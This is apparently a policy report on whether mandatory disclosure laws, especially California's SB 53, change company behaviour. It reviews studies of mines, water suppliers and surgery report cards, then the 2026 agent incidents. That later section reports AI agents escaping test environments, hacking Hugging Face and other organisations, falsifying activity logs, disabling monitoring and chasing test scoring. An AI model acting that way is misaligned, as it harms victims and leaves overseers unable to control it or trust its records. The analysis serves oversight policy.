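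*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity also fell, raising labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, which suggests that the mines changed how they operated. Share prices dropped by an average of 0.41% after an imminent danger notice, and mutual funds sold some of their holdings. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers describing SEC filings as "effectively the billboards of the financial community".

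The main doubt is about timing, because Congress passed the requirement a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and disasters make mines safer even without a new law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran et al., 2015) found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. If the explosion put more pressure on SEC-registered companies than on others, Christensen and colleagues would have mistaken some of the effect of that pressure for an effect of disclosure. They checked this against a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but covered every mine. SEC-registered companies and others responded to that law in the same way, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

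Publicity about one company can also affect others. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began systematically issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA tells local newspapers about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other employers. After a press release, facilities in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. A 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, so the exact figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

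Johnson could observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspected, so the comparison could be misleading if a press release also changed which workplaces OSHA visited, a problem Johnson works through in an appendix. But serious injuries, which are harder to miss, fell as well. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Shaming does little when nobody has such leverage. From 2011 the US Department of Education published annual lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most, and Baker's *Name and Shame* found no consistent effect on prices or enrolment.

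Drinking water is the closest of these cases to a company reporting on itself. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had to mail the report to every household, while small ones only had to make it available. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The obvious weakness is that large suppliers differ from small ones and may have improved for other reasons.

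Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) reached a similar result in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, a national study of more than 46,000 suppliers. They matched suppliers with similar histories and found about 33% fewer health violations, an effect that lasted at least four years. However, suppliers can sample at times and places where they expect clean water, and earlier research found that some did. States also fail to report some violations to the federal government, and government auditors estimated in 2011 that states reported 76% of health violations correctly. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from selective sampling and incomplete reporting rather than cleaner water.

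It is also unclear why suppliers responded. Bennear and Olmstead first thought suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already sent the same data to the state. In the national study, however, suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues therefore think suppliers probably did learn from compiling the reports and improved their procedures. If so, making a company assemble and sign a document can be useful even if few people read it.

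Mines, workplaces and water suppliers already had legal safety standards, and regulators could punish them for violations. Their experience is good evidence for adding disclosure to regulation, but Bennear and Olmstead say more research is needed on whether disclosure can also replace it. SB 53 sets no equivalent of a contaminant limit that an AI developer would have to report exceeding.

### Improving the figure without reducing the harm

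In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and then by surgeon. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient could see risks that were missing from the data. A surgeon could therefore improve a published rate by refusing the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1% chance of dying if she operates. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% chance of dying if she operates and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she operates on everyone, we should expect 2.8 deaths and a published death rate of 2.8%. If she turns away the 20 sickest patients, her published rate falls to 1%, but expected deaths among all 100 rise to 4.8.

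Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a pattern of this kind in national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared the two states that published report cards with other states, and looked at all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. After publication began, surgeons operated on healthier people. Costs rose and patients did worse overall, especially the sickest. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but not enough to offset the harm. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted taking only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Earlier studies had credited the New York cards with large improvements, but they counted only people who had the operation.

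The study assumes that heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trend as patients elsewhere. It also covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later. It is still a serious warning for AI. If a law made Alder publish a score for how often its models help with weapons, Alder could improve the score by making its models safer, or by choosing easier questions and skipping the tests it expected to fail.

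The Toxics Release Inventory has a different problem, which is that companies supply their own numbers. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report each year how much of certain chemicals they release, but the Inventory sets no limit on those releases, so it is closer to a pure disclosure law than the rules for mines or water are.

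Companies went on to report large drops in air emissions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these drops with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved to match. The mismatch could have arisen without companies lying, since monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, and a factory may change how it estimates its emissions without intending to deceive anyone. Reporting can also improve. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that factories' reports on lead became more reliable. But in a later audit, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the Inventory's data on releases from public sewage treatment works were inaccurate, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

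### When disclosure works

The best-known theory of successful disclosure comes from *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They describe a cycle in which people notice the information and change what they buy or demand, and the company notices that and changes what it does. If any step is missing, disclosure has no effect. They therefore favour "targeted transparency", which means simple facts that reach people as they make a decision. Their model example was the Los Angeles restaurant grade. Ho and colleagues point out that this example rested entirely on Jin and Leslie's evidence, so the theory has lost some of its best support, though the mining study fits it well.

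Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think compulsory disclosure usually fails. In a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that it works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. People rarely do, because they face too many disclosures and dislike making complicated decisions about subjects they don't know. Simplifying the documents seldom helps, because the decisions are still complicated.

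Their best examples are mortgage papers, medical consent forms and the terms people accept when they install software. This criticism applies strongly to senators who compare AI reports to nutrition labels. It applies much less to documents written for regulators, journalists and other AI researchers, whose job is to read them. But their point about lawmakers applies to any audience, as California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident shows.

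Disclosure seems most likely to change what companies do when the measure is simple, some reader can punish the company for a bad result, the harm happens often enough for people to see whether it is falling, and someone outside the company checks the figures.

| Industry | What people could read | Who could act on it | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | A letter grade | Diners | County inspectors |
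| Mines | Safety citations | Investors | Federal inspectors |
| Workplaces | A press release about a fine | Workers, mainly where unions were strong | Federal inspectors |
| Drinking water | Contaminants and violations | Customers, and the suppliers themselves | Suppliers' own samples |
| Heart surgery | Death rates | Patients and their doctors | Hospital records, adjusted by the state |
| Chemical plants | Amounts released | Neighbours, press, investors | The plants |
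| Frontier AI under SB 53 | A framework and risk summaries | Staff, customers, investors; the state if a large developer breaks its framework | The developer |

The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to express simply. Nobody can give a model a grade from A to C for its chance of escaping human control, and a grade based on a poor test could encourage developers to train for the test. Phillip Leslie warned that health insurers might likewise change their behaviour to suit a report card's criteria even if the criteria were wrong (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Developers could, however, publish a few simple facts about safety, such as how many times their agents left the test environment or how long their staff used a model before anyone assessed it.

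AI disclosure is somewhat better at reaching readers who can act on it. The workers in Johnson's study needed bargaining power, and top AI researchers have a lot of it because rival companies would hire them. Investors are less certain to help. Those in the SEC study could sell their shares in mine owners the same day, but a developer without publicly traded shares would not face that pressure.

SB 53 is closer to the Toxics Release Inventory than to the mining rule in how much independent checking it involves. Audits could change this, as long as auditors don't become lenient towards the companies that pay them, as many did in Gujarat.

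### The oil spill plan that listed walruses

A safety framework, unlike a count of injuries or violations, describes what a company intends to do. Such a plan can be useless, as the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked for almost three months.

The federal regulator had approved BP's nearly 600-page oil spill response plan for the Gulf. The Associated Press found that the plan listed walruses and sea otters among the animals to protect, although neither lives in the Gulf. It also named a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert. BP had told the government that it could skim and remove about 491,000 barrels of oil a day, but The Washington Post reported in July 2010 that skimmers had collected an average of fewer than 900 a day. At a House hearing that June, members complained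 that other large oil companies had filed nearly identical plans, several of which also mentioned walruses.

Any marine biologist could have spotted the mistake about walruses, but few people had a reason to read the plan before the spill. The more important failure was the claim about skimming, which could only have been checked by sending out the boats. An AI developer could likewise promise to shut down an escaped agent within an hour without ever having tried. Congress could make developers run a drill every year and publish the result, which would be harder to copy from a competitor than a written plan.

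The spill is also an awkward example for people who want licences, because a government agency with the power to reject BP's plan approved it, perhaps without reading it.

### Harms that are too rare to count

Disclosure is easiest to evaluate when bad outcomes are common. Large water suppliers in Massachusetts had violated the law about once every two years, so researchers could tell within a few years whether violations were falling. An AI catastrophe has never happened. Even if a disclosure law cut the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 99%. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

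Ho and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when studying food poisoning, which is far more common. In an earlier version of their paper, they noted that a few outbreaks cause the great majority of hospital admissions. Methods that avoided false alarms were too weak to detect even a substantial benefit from grading.

Companies have the same limited record to learn from. A mining company that neglects safety will soon have injuries to report, but an AI developer that cuts its safety team may see no bad result for years, and its executives may conclude that the team was unnecessary. Investors and customers could make the same mistake. BP's sales and profit margins fell after the spill, as Johnson notes, but customers had not given it that reason to be careful before the spill.

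The usual solution is to count smaller events that might lead to a disaster. This has worked to some extent in mining, where citations and injuries fell together. But a company can count the wrong thing. On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The number of slips and falls on deck had little to do with whether the well would blow out. An AI developer could similarly report fewer rude or inaccurate answers while its agents got better at evading their monitors. There hasn't been an AI catastrophe yet, so nobody can be sure which small events would come before one, though agents escaping their test environment or altering their logs seem much better candidates than most.

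### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Mining and drinking water companies improved when the law required them to give others information that the government already had. This is direct evidence that publication can change what companies do in ways that reporting to a regulator does not. It counts against keeping SB 53's incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidential.

Confidentiality has advantages too. A regulator can receive details that would help criminals if published, and may have staff who understand them. Companies and their employees may also be more candid. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme that removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The programme has collected many reports of near misses that pilots would otherwise have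 had good reason to keep quiet about.

A report to a regulator is most useful if the regulator can act on it. The mine inspectors could issue orders, and the water regulators could enforce legal limits. California's Office of Emergency Services can do neither to an AI developer, so developers that report to it confidentially don't face pressure from publicity or the threat of an order.

A legislature could have officials keep secret how an AI system escaped but publish the date, whether anyone was harmed, and the developer's name, which SB 53's yearly summary will omit. Officials could also follow OSHA's example and announce when a developer breaks its own framework, which might make competitors check that they are following theirs.

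## What AI companies' disclosures have revealed and missed

Researchers were grading AI companies on how much they disclose before any American law required disclosure. The best-known grades come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started in 2023. They list 100 facts a developer could disclose, on subjects such as its training data, its computing power, its model's risks and how customers use the model, and give the developer one point for each fact it discloses. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues.

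The researchers also changed some of the questions in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which may explain part of the fall. The gap between companies is easier to interpret. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies in the middle avoid the embarrassment of a low score and have little reason to aim for a high one.

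The index measures openness rather than safety. For example, IBM can earn points for describing its training data, but that description doesn't show whether an agent could escape from a test environment.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their weights. A zero doesn't prove that security was poor, because a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also get one.

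OpenAI scored highest in that study, with 83%. Less than a year later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. So published evidence of good practice seems to be a weak guide to how well a company controls its models.

Some companies published their disclosures late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. Neither company broke an American law, because SB 53 and its deadlines did not yet exist.

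### What SB 53 has added so far

A developer can meet a legal requirement to publish a safety framework and still commit to very little. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but it would allow the same threshold today because it lets developers set their own. Disclosure at least lets outsiders see the threshold and criticize it.

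The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

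The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model. But OpenAI both wrote the promise and decided what it meant. In California, no one could overrule the company's interpretation unless the Attorney General sued. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law contains no systematic check of compliance and would depend on reporters, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper cited Newsom as a lukewarm supporter, quoting his remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

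State legislators don't seem to know much more than the public does. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Much of what companies must produce is confidential. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an otherwise fairly favourable commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, warns that the summaries could become a formality unless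 the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 are a harder test of disclosure, because the companies had bad news to report. The table lists six of these incidents, with only the first public account of each, because companies don't have to announce when they inform officials.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First public account | Did SB 53 require a report? |
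|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German website | May | Unclear | September, from Reuters | No |
| OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June | By 23 September | 23 September, in press reports | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 9–13 July | After Hugging Face told it, according to OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face | No, according to the state |
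| A Meta model hacked another company | By early August | By 6 August | 6 August, from Meta | No |
| An OpenAI agent escaped during a training run | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September, from OpenAI | Probably not |

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and German incidents. The two "probably not" entries are based on the law's wording and on published accounts of those two incidents, which mention no deaths or injuries and no damage close to $1 billion.

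Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July attack, and its account is among the most detailed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI announced its part in the attack. A smaller victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed the intrusion or worked out who was responsible.

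Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that one company's disclosure made it easier, or more urgent, for the others to follow. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic traced its three breaches to badly configured tests going back to April. Meta also blamed a configuration mistake, made by Irregular, an independent company it had hired to run cybersecurity tests, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline.

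SB 53 also has a small gap affecting testers at outside companies such as Irregular. Late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so a tester who saw a model escape could not rely on the law if her employer punished her for telling the state.

The public learned much more slowly about the German and Australian incidents. Reuters reported the German incident about four months after it happened, and the first press reports of the Australian one came after about three months. The Australian incident involved a government healthcare database, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The four groups filed the suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They list other incidents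 that the press uncovered, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also claim that the companies were investigating thousands of "loss of control" events. No court has tested that figure, which presumably includes many minor events.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the law

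Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is a narrow reading, because the law has a clause on deception and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own activity logs.

Snow may not have known that, because he spoke more than two weeks before researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs. He may also have relied on the exception for evaluations. The office doesn't seem to have changed its position. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

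Even if the attack had qualified, SB 53 would have added little. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 16 July, the 15-day deadline would have let the company wait until 31 July to file a confidential report, ten days after its public disclosure.

A more serious problem is that SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. Under this rule, a developer with poor monitoring notices fewer incidents, and so has fewer to report, than a careful one. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

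People also disagree about when OpenAI should have known. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it barely discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

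Despite those limits, the researchers found errors and omissions in OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI initially said, in a statement quoted by KTVU, that the agents wanted secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were after the answers. METR found that they were mainly interested in the scoring, so hiding the answers better would not prevent a repeat. An ordinary company report might never have corrected the mistake.

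The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the other five incidents. The gap in SB 53 therefore comes from how California defined an incident, not from a weakness of disclosure laws in general. Wiener thinks his vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the attack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

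### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was no mystery, because OpenAI knew that its experimental models could be deceptive and destructive, removed safeguards that it puts in its public products, and tested the models in an environment they could escape from. The complaint also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

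Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The nuisance claim may be hard to prove because the known damage has so far affected a limited number of organisations, so California will probably have to persuade the court to count the risk of worse attacks.

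The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes. Bonta could therefore argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 without making it a separate claim. Even so, the state did not need a law about AI to bring the suit. This supports Ball's view that existing law already gives AI companies something to fear, although no court has yet ruled on either claim.

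The choice of law affects the penalties. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for every person a company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court to order changes in how it tests models, which would affect OpenAI's conduct much more directly than anything in SB 53.

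OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK. By the day of the suit, it had publicly reported 27 of these incidents, or about a third. The rest were not all trivial. The state alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems and misused services that belong to others, including the software library RubyGems. OpenAI might still have judged the unreported incidents too trivial to announce, since losing control can mean only that an agent reached a website it was not supposed to visit.

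Bonta claims that OpenAI has failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). If the state cannot get answers with a subpoena, an ordinary reader of a transparency report is unlikely to get them.

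OpenAI disputes this account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand why its models misbehave. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and kept talking to the Attorney General, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar breaches and California has not sued them over these. The four advocacy groups, however, sued OpenAI's rivals as well. They also relied on the Unfair Competition Law, because only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

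Pusateri and Bonta may both be right about transparency. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 required, but much less about most of the other incidents.

The most worrying episode in the suit came after OpenAI had improved its security. On 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes, a big improvement on learning of an attack from its victim days later, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours. OpenAI disclosed the episode within five days, according to Press Trust of India. Better monitoring and prompt disclosure did not ensure that the run was stopped quickly.

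Fifteen states besides California have also acted, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. They wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it can show that they are safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). None of these states has a law like SB 53, and they based their demands on consumer protection and privacy laws. The letter can't force OpenAI to stop, but the states could file their own lawsuits.

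### Whether disclosure worked

On a favourable reading, facts about the attack reached the people who could use them. Within four months of Hugging Face's announcement, California had held a hearing, investigated and sued, and 15 other states had made demands. The legislators behind the three state disclosure laws had also asked companies to agree on a slower pace. Bonta's case also relies on material OpenAI published. He cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research paper a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

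But hardly any of this information came from a disclosure law. Hugging Face and Reuters had no duty to publish what they knew, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta apparently had no duty under SB 53 to report their incidents. The count of 80 came from an investigation. So the events of 2026 are good evidence that information can lead to action, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 produces that information.

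Voluntary disclosure may also become less common. OpenAI published embarrassing findings, and the state quoted them in a lawsuit. A lawyer at another company might reasonably conclude that it is safer to write less. Silence is also risky, since Bonta criticizes OpenAI in his complaint for what it left out, but a company that says nothing may never be investigated. This is one of the better arguments for compulsory disclosure, because honest developers don't put themselves at a disadvantage if every developer has to report the same events.

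The main weakness of these disclosures is their timing. In all six incidents, the public learned of the problem after the agents had gone where they should not have. Incident reports can only come afterward, but other documents should have given some warning. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. OpenAI could have reported this to the Office of Emergency Services before July in a quarterly summary of internal risks, if it had assessed those risks and described them candidly.

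Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell whether OpenAI sent such a warning, because the summaries are confidential. Incident reports are confidential too. Of the known cases, the agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI are perhaps the most likely to meet SB 53's criteria for deception, since they seem to have been doing ordinary work rather than taking a test. The public can't find out whether the company reported them. The state's first yearly summary may not help either, because if it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing met the definition, developers failed to notice what their agents did, or they noticed and didn't report it.

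## Weighing too little regulation against too much

Congress will have to decide how strictly to regulate AI before anyone knows how dangerous it is or how well California's law works. If it regulates too little, it may allow a disaster that a reasonable rule would have prevented. If it regulates too much, people will lose medicines and other products that AI would have brought them, small companies may give up because they can't afford to comply, and American developers may fall behind foreign ones. Both mistakes are hard to see in advance, because nobody can name the patient whom an undiscovered drug would have saved, and a company that is about to cause a disaster may look much like any other.

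### The evidence dilemma

A government that regulates AI early may write bad rules, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. The California Legislature calls this problem the "evidence dilemma".

Early guesses also tend to last. The compute thresholds in American bills follow President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump revoked the order, but its threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law.

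Waiting to regulate also carries risks. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS finds this requirement, one of the bill's most controversial, in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In September 2026, an OpenAI training run allegedly continued for two hours after the company noticed that an agent had escaped. The 2024 requirement might not have helped, because a company that can stop a run may still be slow to do so, but it looks more sensible now than it did when legislators dropped it.

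More evidence won't necessarily resolve the dilemma either. The most convincing proof that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe.

### A test for a single rule

A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

probability of disaster × share of that probability the rule removes × loss > cost of the rule

Suppose a rule cuts a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth 1% × 10% × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the smallest financial loss that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, the same rule is worth only $1 million.

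We can also use the test to find how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost. A rule that costs $100 million pays for itself against a $1 trillion disaster if it lowers the probability by one in 10,000. Supporters of a cheap rule therefore need only a good reason to think that it reduces the risk by at least that much, not a precise estimate of the risk itself. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor.

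The cost of a rule has to include lost or delayed benefits, as well as legal fees and paperwork. A rule can also increase the risk, for example if it holds back careful developers while a reckless one takes the lead.

### When the legislature can decide twice

The test treats regulation as a single choice, but a legislature can start with one rule and change it later. Imagine one that votes now and again in three years. The following numbers are illustrative:

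- There is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, it will cause one $1 trillion disaster, either before the second vote or in the three years after it.
- Strict rules cost $20 billion in each period, mostly in delayed benefits, and prevent 80% of the disasters that would otherwise happen while they are in force.
- Disclosure costs $1 billion in each period. It prevents nothing directly, but may tell the legislature before the second vote that AI is dangerous.

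The assumption that disclosure prevents nothing directly is pessimistic, given how mines and water suppliers responded to disclosure. The table shows the average total cost of each policy, including disasters, in billions of dollars. A dangerous AI has a 10% chance of causing its disaster before the second vote in the slow cases, and an 80% chance in the fast case.

| Policy | Slow danger, reports always reveal it | Slow danger, reports reveal it half the time | Fast danger, reports always reveal it |
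|---|---|---|---|
| No rule in either period | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disclosure now, strict rules later if reports reveal danger | 32 | 67 | 86 |
| Strict rules in both periods | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict rules and disclosure now, strict rules later only if reports reveal danger | 44 | 79 | 44 |

Disclosure does best in the first column. The $32 billion consists of $10 billion in expected harm before the second vote, $2 billion for the reports, $18 billion in harm that strict rules later fail to prevent, and a little under $2 billion for those rules. The rules cost so little on average because the legislature imposes them only if it learns that AI is dangerous, which happens in 10% of cases.

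In the second column, the reports miss half of the dangers and the legislature mistakes a lack of reported danger for safety. Disclosure is then worse than strict rules, and would have to reveal about 60% of dangers to match them. Relaxing strict rules because of misleading reports is worse still. These results are a good reason to worry about SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which apparently did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

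Disclosure also fails in the third column, however good the reports are, because most of the harm comes before anyone can use the reports. With perfect reports, disclosure beats permanent strict rules only if a dangerous AI has less than about a 46% chance of striking before the second vote. In the fast case, the best policy is to start with strict rules and relax them if the reports are reassuring.

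The example favours disclosure in one respect by assuming that the government can write and enforce strict rules as soon as it wants them. Bullock argues that officials can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months, so they should start now. The June discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ten times its present budget. If Congress spends the first period only collecting reports, it may have good evidence by the second vote but no officials able to act on it.

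### What an unlimited loss does to the test

Some people think that extinction would be an infinite loss. If so, the test stops being useful, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite. A rule that removes a millionth of the risk would pass however burdensome it was, and so would a rule that removes nine-tenths of it, so the test can't be used to rank them. A law that speeds up AI would also pass if AI had even a tiny net chance of saving humanity from something else.

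Very large finite losses cause nearly the same problem as infinite ones. If extinction prevented a quadrillion future lives and we valued each at $1 million, lowering the risk by one in a billion would be worth $1 trillion. A government that reasoned this way could demand almost any sacrifice from people alive today.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say they think the argument from future generations is unsuitable for democratic governments. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A government using it would value the lives at stake as it does when judging a road safety rule. The loss would then be finite, so the cost of a rule would still matter.

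### How much safety is worth buying

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does a calculation of this kind. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

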